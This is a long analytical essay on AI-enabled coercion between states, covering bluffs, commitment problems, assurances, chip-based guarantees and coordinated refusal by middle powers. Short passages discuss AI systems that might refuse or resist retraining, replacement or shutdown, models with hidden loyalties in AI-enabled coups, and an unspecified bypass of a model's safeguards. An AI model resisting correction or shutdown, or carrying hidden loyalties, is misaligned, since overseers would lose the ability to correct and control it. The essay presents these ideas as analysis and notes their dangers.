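The compliance test depends on what the target believes, so a convincing bluff can compel as well as a real weapon. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that the United States could hint at capabilities that do not exist, especially in poorly understood areas of science. AI fits that description well. But his purpose is to strengthen deterrence and complicate a rival's planning, and a rival that is deterred may never find out that the weapon was imaginary. A bluff meant to compel has a deadline, and if the target refuses, the coercer must do nothing or use a weaker weapon, and either will make its next threat less credible.

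Leaders can also exaggerate without any such plan. Trump told the New York Post that American forces had captured Maduro with the help of a secret "discombobulator", which he said made enemy equipment stop working. Iyer and Sciutto report in *Trump claims secret 'discombobulator' weapon was used to help capture Maduro* that a senior American official told CNN Trump may have conflated several tools into one weapon that does not exist. The boast had some basis, because American forces had used cyber tools to disable Venezuelan early-warning and other defence systems.

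Foreign governments have no good way to separate the truth from the exaggeration. A government that believes too much may waste money on defences against an imaginary weapon or, more dangerously, attack before the supposed advantage grows. If it learns to ignore such boasts, it may also ignore an accurate warning, which would lower p when the coercer's capability was real.

### Breakthroughs that nobody sees

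Rivals can also miss a real capability. Pruet and colleagues observe that science has always depended on human researchers, which limited its pace and gave other states some idea of what was coming. But an advance made by AI inside a small data centre might be practically impossible to see from outside. Satellites also could not photograph the better intelligence processing that Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours.

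A secret breakthrough can lead to a war that neither side would have chosen with better information. Mahnken warns that rivals who discount real but secret capabilities may become overconfident enough to use force. Healey gives a hypothetical example based on Sunburst, the Russian espionage campaign that penetrated American government networks and came to light in late 2020. If nobody had found it before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration would have badly underestimated how much harm Putin could do. Russia would have had real power over the United States, but that power would have given it no influence until it revealed its access.

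Secrecy can also keep leaders from understanding their own side's capabilities. According to Green and Long, very few American officials have a full view of the country's secret programmes. Players in classified war games may hear only that a capability exists and have to trust that it works, which led one wargamer to call such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may fail if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. A president could make a demand without knowing the best threat available to back it, or rely on a threat that none of his advisers understands.

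### How long AI will let states keep secrets

Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will reduce how long states can keep social and technological secrets. Social secrets concern people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. AI might work out roughly what the ministers said from patterns in their behaviour, without a spy or a leak. Technological secrets concern the physical world or mathematics. For example, the British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a way for people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years before outsiders rediscovered it and described it publicly. A sufficiently capable AI could rediscover such secrets without stealing anything.

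Both changes matter for coercion. A leader that uncovered a target's social secrets could learn which losses the target's government fears most and how far it is prepared to go. But the target's AI might also discover the weakness that the leader's threat depends on. The state with better AI should do better in both respects, although a lead of a few months would not protect a technological secret for long. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as the AI Security Institute once estimated, almost anyone might be able to find a flaw next year that only the leader's AI can find today.

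Pruet and colleagues point out that testing existing models gives little warning of what later ones will uncover, while American law and practice protect some information for 50 or 75 years and some weapons designs indefinitely. They do not predict how long secrets will last.

If secrets do become shorter-lived, states will also lose less by revealing them. A state that expects its rival to find a weakness within six months gives up only six months of advantage by disclosing it, where it might once have given up decades. It also has a reason to make its demand before the advantage disappears, which leaves less time to check that the capability works.

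## Mistrust and the promise to stop after compliance

A coercer that has proved its capability can still fail if the target doubts its promise to stop after compliance. In the base case, the threatened harm H is 100, and the target puts the chance of suffering it at p = 0.6 if it refuses and q = 0.1 if it complies. Raising q to 0.35 cuts (p − q)H from 50 to 25, so the target refuses to give up something worth 30. It doesn't think the coercer is bluffing, because it still puts the chance of punishment for refusing at 0.6. To change its mind, the coercer would have to threaten more than 120 units of harm, up from 60 in the base case.

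Iraq's government seems to have reasoned like this after the 1991 Gulf War. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it complied or not. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme after obtaining assurances in 2003 that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against him, a precedent that any government told to give up its AI programme would know.

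Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the difficulty an "assurance dilemma" because making a threat more credible makes the promise to withhold it less credible. He finds that strong states prevail only about a third of the time. In the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only where war would break out without them. But a target that suspects the coercer of wanting to dominate it is likely to need an assurance.

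### The commitment problem

The target may mistrust the coercer because it does not know what the coercer wants, but Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that mistrust can persist even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a state whose power is growing cannot make a binding promise not to use the stronger bargaining position it will have later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

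Some invented numbers illustrate his model. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so owning all of it for ever is worth 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today. The war would do it damage worth 1 and settle the division for good, so fighting now is worth 4 to it. Next year the rising state's chance of victory will climb to 80 per cent and stay there. The rising state will then demand 0.9 a year, the most the declining state would concede rather than fight.

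Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining state, so the declining state fights. An equal split for ever would give it 5, and both states would prefer that to war, but the rising state cannot bind itself to honour the split next year. With a smaller shift in power, one that raised the rising state's chance of victory to only 55 per cent, peace could be worth 4.15 to the declining state, and it would not fight.

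Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. A target is in the same position when its rival's AI lead widens. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

The problem also arises when the thing demanded is itself a source of power. In Fearon's example, the islands Stalin wanted from Finland in 1939 were tiny, but the Finns believed he would use them to press for more, as he was already doing in the Baltic states. Powell (2006) argues that this kind of conflict has the same basic mechanism as wars that states start because they expect to weaken. Fearon adds that the danger comes from concessions that shift the military odds a long way in one step. If the states could trade the territory in small enough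 pieces, each changing the odds only slightly, they could keep adjusting the bargain and avoid war.

### Goliath's curse

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses reputation to explain why threats so often fail against much weaker states. A target that gives in shows that it can be coerced, which invites further demands. The coercer can compensate the target for this loss of reputation by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate the loss and so offer too little.

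Suppose a damaged reputation adds 25 to the target's V of 30. The target in the base case now refuses at H = 100, because 55 is more than 50. A side payment worth just over 5 would persuade it to comply, if the coercer realised one was needed.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* points out that strength also tempts states to ask for more. In 1939 Soviet negotiators tried to find Finland's limit by repeatedly pointing to an island on a map and asking whether Finland might give it up. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to go along with it. Stalin passed up several chances to accept a Finnish counter-offer because he did not believe Finland would dare to fight. Oddly, Sechser's model implies that threats may succeed more often against targets known to be stubborn, because the coercer asks them for less.

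The wider evidence supports the idea that targets consider future threats when deciding whether to give in. Sechser tested this on more than 200 coercive threats in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) and found that states give in more readily when they do not expect future challenges. Cebul and colleagues describe another of his studies, in which targets resisted more often if the coercer was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before or could project power over long distances. A state whose AI can reach networks on any continent is, for this purpose, close to every target.

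Cebul and colleagues accept these findings but doubt the explanation. They think a target refuses because it expects intolerable demands whether or not it complies, so it may as well keep what it has for now. On Sechser's account, a coercer can win compliance by offering better terms, but on theirs, better terms do little good until the target believes the coercer will stick to them. Their explanation seems to fit a very large AI lead better, because a reputation for toughness protects a state only from rivals that would suffer from its resistance, and a leader that far ahead might not.

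### An experiment on assurances

Historical data show when targets resisted, but seldom why they did. Cebul and colleagues therefore ran an online survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents acted as policy advisers in a fictional crisis, set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces in the East China Sea if the United States refused.

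The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether respondents read that China had kept to a 2020 deal settling a similar dispute with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to make trouble if the United States refused, how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist.

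| Change in the story | Belief in China's promise (0–4 scale) | Belief in its threat (0–4 scale) | Willingness to resist (four-step scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | +0.34 | No clear change | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, power made China's threat more believable and its promise to stop after compliance less believable. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and left respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it damaged the promise. Cebul and colleagues note that respondents were initially unsure whether China would act, which left plenty of room for the threat to gain credibility. They suggest that if a target already believes the threat, extra power might mostly damage the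 promise. This would apply to an AI leader that had just demonstrated its capability, but they did not test such a case.

The effects are also small, and the two facts explain only a few per cent of the differences between respondents' answers. Americans deciding about uninhabited islands run by an ally had little to lose, so their answers are weak evidence about a government that fears for its survival. The experiment is still good evidence that people think about what happens after a concession.

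### Why a halt to AI development is the hardest demand

An AI programme, like the territory Stalin wanted from Finland, helps its owner resist the next demand. A target may therefore refuse to halt its programme even if it trusts the coercer not to inflict the harm once it complies. In the base case, with q at 0.1, suppose that the programme is worth 30. If the target keeps the programme, its defences will improve enough to limit the next threat to 50 units, and it can refuse a second demand worth another 30. If it gives the programme up, the next threat will still be 100 units, and it will have to concede again. The target would therefore lose 60 in total by conceding now, which is more than (p − q)H, so it refuses.

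A halt is also hard to reverse. A target that trails by seven months and stops for a year would be 19 months behind by the end, even if the leader did not speed up. If the leader broke its promise at any point during that year, the target could not quickly make up the lost time.

Fearon's condition suggests asking for less at a time, such as a cap on the largest training runs in return for some matching limit. This works only if small changes in AI capability cause small changes in the balance of power. If AI advances speed up further AI research, even a modest cap could eventually leave the state that accepts it at a large disadvantage.

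Fearon also observes that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let rivals make compensating territorial gains. An AI leader could do this by sharing chips or models, but each model shared would shrink the lead on which its threat depends. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence would not have the same effect, because benefits such as new medicines make a country better off without helping it resist.

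### Promising not to "trample"

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to solve this problem. They worry that rivals may expect the United States to use an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to destroy them as independent countries, which the paper calls "trampling". A rival that feared this might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, but think the fear could be dangerous anyway. They ask how the United States could show that it would not trample anyone.

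The promise not to threaten a rival's survival is narrower than the one a coercer needs, which is to make no further demands once the rival complies. A leader could keep the narrower promise and still demand inspections, trade concessions or a halt to AI development. The rival would therefore still have reason to resist the first demand, for fear that more would follow.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to any such promise. The "power shift problem" is that a country's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could punish it. The "type shift problem" is that leaders and their aims change. A rival that trusts the current president might still worry about the next one, or suspect that overwhelming power would change the current one.

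They then consider two ways to make a promise credible. Spending money up front to show good intentions does not work, because a state planning to dominate its rivals would gladly spend it too, to be left alone until it was ready. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but in their model it has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to the state's reputation is probably too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

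Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, and it would have to last only until the rivals caught up. This is reasonable if the leader has threatened no one, but a rival whose cities it has just threatened to black out will have much less doubt that it would abuse its advantage.

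### Limits in models and in law

One of their proposals is for the United States to have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The aim is for American systems to refuse to help with an attack of this kind.

A rival could read a published specification but could not easily check that the system followed it. Training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would also need to know that there was no secret model without the limits. Limits on AI systems also would not cover everything those systems had helped to invent. A model that refused to plan an attack might still have contributed to research that others could turn into a weapon.

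Models increasingly help build their successors, so the limits would have to pass from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest suggest that a model could refuse to help build any successor that lacked them. They admit that this would be extremely difficult and dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system that turns out to have the wrong goals.

Institutional checks are easier for outsiders to see. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, publish rules for its own use of AI and give Congress more say over first strikes. The Pentagon could also tell more than a handful of people in Congress about its most secret AI-derived weapons.

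These checks are also easy to undo or avoid. The Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A 2014 bill that would have required consultation defined a significant conflict as one involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. The law on covert action has exceptions that could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Tighter rules would help a target somewhat by making a sudden attack slower to authorise and more likely to leak. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might also alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

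### Guarantees built into chips

A promise enforced by hardware would depend less on who was in office. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips fitted with a second processor that could let others verify what the chip had done and would do. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the chip and the processor. A country might use such chips to show that it had not trained a forbidden kind of model.

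The target would first have to trust the chips, which might be hard because people have long speculated that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. They think this duplication might raise the added cost from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent, which governments could probably accept.

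Inspectors would also have to watch production. If they thoroughly tested one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance would be over 99 per cent with 5,000 compromised devices, but less than 10 per cent with 100. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a secret attempt to train a huge model, which takes many chips. It offers almost no protection against someone copying a powerful model out of the system, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device.

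The leader could evade the arrangement by making or stockpiling ordinary chips. An international body would therefore need a register of factories, chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones. If this worked, it would be the hardest of these promises to break unnoticed. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so it cannot reassure a target that has 48 hours to answer an ultimatum.

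### Deposits and self-locking weapons

Patell and Guest also explore three more speculative measures, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today.

| Measure | Could the target verify it? | Could the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow: the leader keeps valuable assets, such as AI chips, in another country, which can seize or destroy them if it attacks | Fairly easily, since the chips are outside the leader's control | It could seize them back, or stop needing them |
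| Active shields: weapons that work only in response to an attack | Only with deep access to the weapons | It could build ordinary weapons, or trick the shields into detecting an attack |
| Automatic degradation: a mechanism that disables the leader's own military data centres if it strikes first | Only with access to the mechanism and its sensors | It could build new systems outside the mechanism |

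Escrow looks the most practical, because the leader could keep using the chips remotely while another government physically controlled them. But a deposit that is enormous today could become too small to hold the leader to its promise. If AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, assets worth 5 per cent of its annual output today would be worth only half a per cent, and the leader might willingly forfeit them.

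A simple lock on a weapon is easier to trust than a complex one. Either side can fool a weapon that has to determine whether its owner is under attack, whereas a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its location. Even then, the rival would have to know that the leader had no missiles without this lock.

### Coercive cooperation

Another approach is to change the demand so that the target needs to trust the coercer less. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, proposes this in *Coercive Cooperation*. One state would press another to accept terms that made both safer, such as a joint move to defensive weapons, and each side could inspect the other's weapons. He expects advanced AI to make such defences possible by designing and building them on a huge scale. In the compliance test, the target's gain in safety would lower V, and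 inspection would lower q.

The pressure would come mostly from the danger of the arms race itself. Drexler borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a state to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. "If we both carry on like this, either of us could be destroyed" is a warning. It doesn't require the target to believe the coercer would act against its own interests, and it is less humiliating to heed than a threat.

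Drexler illustrates the idea with rough scores. If both states cooperate, each gets 95. If one comes to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could gain 100 or lose 100. He concludes that informed states that are confident in each other would choose to cooperate, because seeking domination offers barely more than cooperation and risks a terrible loss.

The conclusion depends on the two sides being evenly matched. With even odds, the arms race is worth 0 on average, and a state should prefer the deal if it thinks there is more than a 51 per cent chance that the other will keep it. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth 80 to it, and it would want to be more than 92 per cent sure that its rival will keep the deal before giving up the race. The weaker state, facing an average loss of 80, should accept the deal even if it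 is only 11 per cent sure that the leader will keep it. On these scores, a large lead makes the weaker state more willing to accept the deal and the leader less willing to offer it.

Verification remains the weak point. A target could check a shared defensive system more easily than a promise about intentions, because both sides would have access to the system. But the leader's better AI might still get round the defences or the inspections without the target noticing. Drexler also writes that a state signals possible hostile intent if it understands the offer and still refuses it. That inference is risky, since a state may refuse because it doubts the offer, as the Soviet Union doubted the Baruch Plan. A leader that took refusal as proof of hostility could end up threatening a rival that only wanted better guarantees.

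## Coordinated refusal by the threatened states

The calculations so far assume that each target faces the coercer alone, but a state with a large AI lead would probably make demands of several governments. Halting one rival's AI development, for example, would be worth little to the leader if the others continued. China could refuse such a demand by itself because it has nuclear weapons, while middle powers such as Japan, Canada and Germany would have more need to refuse together.

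Coordinated refusal means that states facing the same coercer reject its demands and help one another withstand the punishment. They might lend repair crews and spare transformers, reroute electricity or share AI models that find and fix software flaws. This help reduces H, the harm each target expects to suffer, and need not hurt the coercer. Coordinated refusal therefore differs from a military alliance, whose members promise to fight for each other, and from joint sanctions, such as the exclusion of Russian banks from SWIFT, which aim to punish an offender. Even states too weak to fight or punish the coercer can take part.

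### A game between two targets

Suppose a coercer makes the same demand of two states, each with the base-case values V = 30, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. A state that refuses alone faces 100 units of harm. If both refuse and help each other recover, each faces 50. A state that complies gets no help, so it would suffer the full 100 if the coercer broke its word. The table shows the expected loss to one state.

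| | The other state refuses | The other state complies |
|---|---|---|
| This state refuses | 30 | 60 |
| This state complies | 40 | 40 |

Each state does better by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is refusing or complying. Joint refusal and joint compliance are both stable, because neither state can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

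Both states lose less if they refuse together, but each takes a greater risk by refusing. A state should refuse only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. That confidence can be hard to reach in a larger group. If five states all need to refuse, and each thinks any other member is 90 per cent likely to do so, each puts the chance that all four others will refuse at 66 per cent, which is just too low. A group that could still succeed after losing a member would be much sturdier.

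The help must also cut the harm by more than a third. Otherwise, a state loses less by complying, whatever the other state does. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together than apart, but nobody has measured how much of a national blackout the neighbours could offset. They can send electricity only where power lines connect them, and a spare transformer is useful only if it is compatible with the grid that needs it.

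### Whether states stand together

International relations scholars have long debated whether states balance, by joining forces against a dangerous power, or bandwagon, by siding with it. Coordinated refusal is more likely if states balance. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, reasoned that a state risks its survival if it lets a potential hegemon grow too strong. Siding with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", which here means counting on q to stay low.

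Walt later studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and concluded in *The origins of alliances* that states are more likely to join together against a threat than to ally with it. In his theory, states respond to threats and not simply to power, so a leading state that issues ultimatums gives others more reason to unite than one that is merely strong. He made an exception for very weak states, which Wikipedia's *Balance of threat* describes as more likely to bandwagon, or ally with the threat. A big enough AI lead might make many countries that weak.

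Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made the best-known case against expecting a coalition in their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*. According to Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, they predicted that international constraints on the leading state would weaken once its power passed a certain threshold. An article in the *Special Issue "World Out of Balance"* (2011) of a Cambridge journal quotes their view that counterbalancing the United States would remain "prohibitively costly" for other major powers. It also describes how little came of opposition to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The opponents together had ample economic power, but France, Germany and a few partners held a widely mocked "chocolate summit", and China and Russia signed no formal agreement.

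That history is weaker evidence about coercion than it seems, because the United States was not threatening France or Germany in 2003. They opposed the war but had little to fear from it. Christopher Layne adds, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, that people who look only for military counterweights miss subtler behaviour such as "leash-slipping", in which states become strong enough to act without the leader's permission. Many national AI programmes fit that description.

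The two theories may each be right about a different size of lead. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) argues that a rising power at first attracts allies. As it grows stronger, the allies leave and its opponents mobilise. If it keeps growing, eventually no group can defeat it, and the others have to side with it. Coordinated refusal would be most likely in the middle stage. A lead that grew over a decade would give a coalition years to form, but a sudden jump in AI capability could leave almost no time between others becoming alarmed and resistance becoming hopeless.

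### How a coercer could divide its targets

In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union dealt with its Baltic neighbours one at a time. Estonia accepted Soviet bases first, Latvia a week later, and Lithuania five days after that. Talks with Finland began only after all three had accepted. Estonia and Latvia had been allies since 1923, but neither fought for the other.

A state that has not yet received a demand has to decide whether to help one that has. In the example, standing together saves each state 10 units, the difference between 40 and 30. Suppose that helping a neighbour today means giving up 8 units and guarantees the neighbour's help later. A state that is certain it will receive a demand should help, but one that sees only an even chance should stay out, because it can expect to save only 5 units in return for the 8.

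Side payments are another way to break up a coalition. The coercer needs to offer one of the two states only slightly more than 10 units, perhaps in cheap chips or a trade deal. The other state is then alone and complies without payment. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states often join the stronger side for gain. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes one such gain, in which great powers could give middle powers exclusive access to AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. A Chatham House research paper considers full alignment with one superpower the most coherent strategy for many middle powers.

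Leicht (2026) gives a plausible example in *The Moonshot*. If middle powers tried to build a leading AI model together, the United States could offer Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls to stay out. He doubts that Britain would refuse. He proposes that members commit most of the money, staff and facilities in advance, so that a defector cannot take them back. In the two-state example, if leaving meant forfeiting 20 units, the coercer would have to offer more than 30 instead of 10.

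A coercer could also threaten to cut off the models, chips and cloud services its targets use. Suppose this adds 50 units to the harm, and the two states cannot replace what they lose. Even if they help each other with everything else, each now faces 100 units of harm, so refusing together carries an expected loss of 60. Complying carries an expected loss of 45, because the coercer might still inflict the full 150. Each state now loses less by complying, whatever the other does, so refusing together is no longer a stable outcome. To make it stable again, the two states would need substitutes that offset more than half of the added harm. Open-weight models might do that for office work or programming, but a hospital or power company would need to have tested the substitute beforehand.

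### Dependence on foreign AI

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could impose such a cutoff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic believed the government issued it because of a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

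Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. They were not coercion, because the government had made no demand of any foreign country, and Leicht thinks the harm to allies was an accident of domestic policy. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) notes that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A coercer that also had to cut off its own citizens would hurt itself by carrying out the threat. Better identity checks would reduce that harm and so make the threat more believable.

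In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that middle powers should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. By June, governments on three continents had AI strategies aimed at avoiding that choice, according to *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026). IPPR's *Locked in* reports that the United States has asked laboratories to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, and considers it a realistic possibility that Britain could lose access to critical systems. Segal suggests that companies might also cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

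Buying "sovereign AI" does not necessarily end a country's reliance on US vendors. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford study of products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. These products often give a country more control over where its data is stored and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors that remain subject to American law.

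Governments' response to the June cutoff looks more like bandwagoning than refusal. Later that month, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would have told 35 governments they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent. Its immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but Brookings points out that the letter does not name China and could equally apply to an independent group of middle powers.

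### Proposals for joint action

Middle powers do have leverage, because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, wafers, memory chips and other goods that American AI firms need. Winter-Levy and colleagues think this leverage would be useful in almost any future, and most useful if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. One plan, from the research group Forethought, would trade chips for guaranteed access to American models. The most confrontational proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would organise a coalition to stop any country from building AI far beyond human ability.

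| Proposal | What members would do | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Modular sovereignty (Brookings) | Pool large training runs, computing and public purchasing, while still buying from American suppliers | Several hundred billion dollars, binding purchase commitments and, for new EU borrowing, probably the consent of every member state |
| A shared frontier model (Leicht) | Build a model as good as the best American ones | About $500 billion over four years, 3 million advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power |
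| Chips for access (Forethought) | Keep supplying the United States in return for its best models | A believable threat to supply China instead |
| A ban on superintelligence (*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*) | Impose escalating penalties in unison on any state that crosses agreed limits | Members with at least 20 per cent of the world's economy and 20 per cent of its people |

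Modular sovereignty comes closest to coordinated refusal, because it would help members keep critical systems running without making a threat. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that an alternative to American and Chinese technology is viable only if middle powers agree on standards and combine their purchasing. Middle powers have not pooled money quickly. The EU, for example, announced its plan for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025 but did not invite bids until almost 18 months later.

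Leicht's project would do the most to remove dependence, but it would be very exposed to pressure while under way because it would need millions of chips of a kind American firms design. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, because of their ties to the United States and their need for its protection. Without them, the coalition would lack some of its best potential technical talent and chip suppliers. Every six months of delay would also add about $100 billion to the project's cost, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Leicht says that readers may take his plan as proof that the idea would never work.

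Forethought and Brookings disagree about supply chains. Forethought wants middle powers to be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them access, while Brookings warns that using their exports as a weapon would invite the confrontation they hope to avoid. A Japanese threat to turn to China would also be hard to believe, because Japan relies on American protection against China. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the related strategy of tying European industry closely to American laboratories because she expects it to leave Europe more captive.

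The superintelligence ban is itself an attempt at compellence, and its supporters concede that even total economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed it was close to winning. But its design handles the problem of expectations well. The agreement would take effect only once enough states had signed, so no state would have to defy a superpower alone. The EU and India together would probably just meet both thresholds. All members would impose penalties automatically and simultaneously, which would spread any retaliation among them. A mutual aid pact could use the same rules.

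### Refusal inside the leading state

A coercer also needs people to carry out its threats. If the target thinks those people might refuse, p falls. In the base case, a target facing the coercer alone would prefer to resist only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that they would refuse. Smaller doubts matter when two targets might resist together. If a one-in-six chance of refusal cuts p from 0.6 to 0.5, each state needs to be only 40 per cent sure that the other will resist, instead of 67 per cent.

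The clearest recent evidence comes from companies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a firm can object to how its government uses AI. Segal describes the Pentagon's response as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. In June, Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was mistaken. A government can also switch suppliers, and the three leading American firms are so close in ability that losing one might not delay it for long. Forethought suggests that data centres in allied countries would strengthen the firms' bargaining position with Washington.

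There is less evidence about officials and soldiers. Stanislav Petrov's judgement in 1983 that a missile warning was false shows that one officer can matter, but nobody had ordered him to attack. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them. The paper is about seizures of power at home, but the argument also applies to threats abroad. A cyberattack already needs few people, and automation could reduce the number who are able to refuse. The paper's proposed safeguards include rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers would make it harder for one firm to plant a disloyal system, but it would also make it easier for a government to get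 round one firm's refusal.

AI systems might refuse too, if developers trained them to. In Payne's simulated crises, however, none of the three language models seemed to balk at making threats. Forethought would like superintelligent systems to refuse to help the United States crush other countries, but admits that a binding refusal would have to survive every attempt to retrain, replace or switch off the system. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, which few governments would accept just to reassure a rival.

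### Speed and advance commitments

Coordinated refusal would probably fail if states had to negotiate it during a crisis. Leicht thinks American AI is advancing so fast that the rest of the world is falling behind. Foreign governments had no chance to discuss the June order before it took effect, and an automated cyberattack could spread before their leaders had arranged a call.

A compellent demand, however, must give the target time to comply. The 48 hours that Trump gave Iran in March would be too short for several governments to write a plan for mutual aid, but long enough to carry out one they already had. They could agree beforehand which crews and equipment each would send, keep stocks of chips and transformers, and make sure important services could switch to another model. The aid could even be automatic, because sending engineers to a blacked-out neighbour is useful no matter who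 caused the blackout. Automatic retaliation, by contrast, might hit the wrong country if investigators misidentified the attacker.

Timing also matters for agreements with the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China could agree to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. But whichever built it first would then have no incentive to keep its word, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. A pact among targets is less vulnerable to this problem, because a member that expects the others to refuse also gains by refusing.

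Threatened states can arrange mutual aid faster than they can build rival models and chip factories, which takes years. The harder task is to give each government enough confidence, before a demand arrives, that the others will help. Joint repair exercises would probably build more of that confidence than another declaration, because watching neighbours' crews restore a substation gives a government some evidence of whether they would come in a crisis.

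## How fear of coercion affects stability before any demand

Governments that fear a future ultimatum can stockpile electrical transformers and train repair crews. They can also build more nuclear weapons, prepare to fire them sooner, sabotage the leading country's AI laboratories or start a war. Any of these more aggressive responses could cause a crisis even if the feared capability never arrives, because governments act on what they expect.

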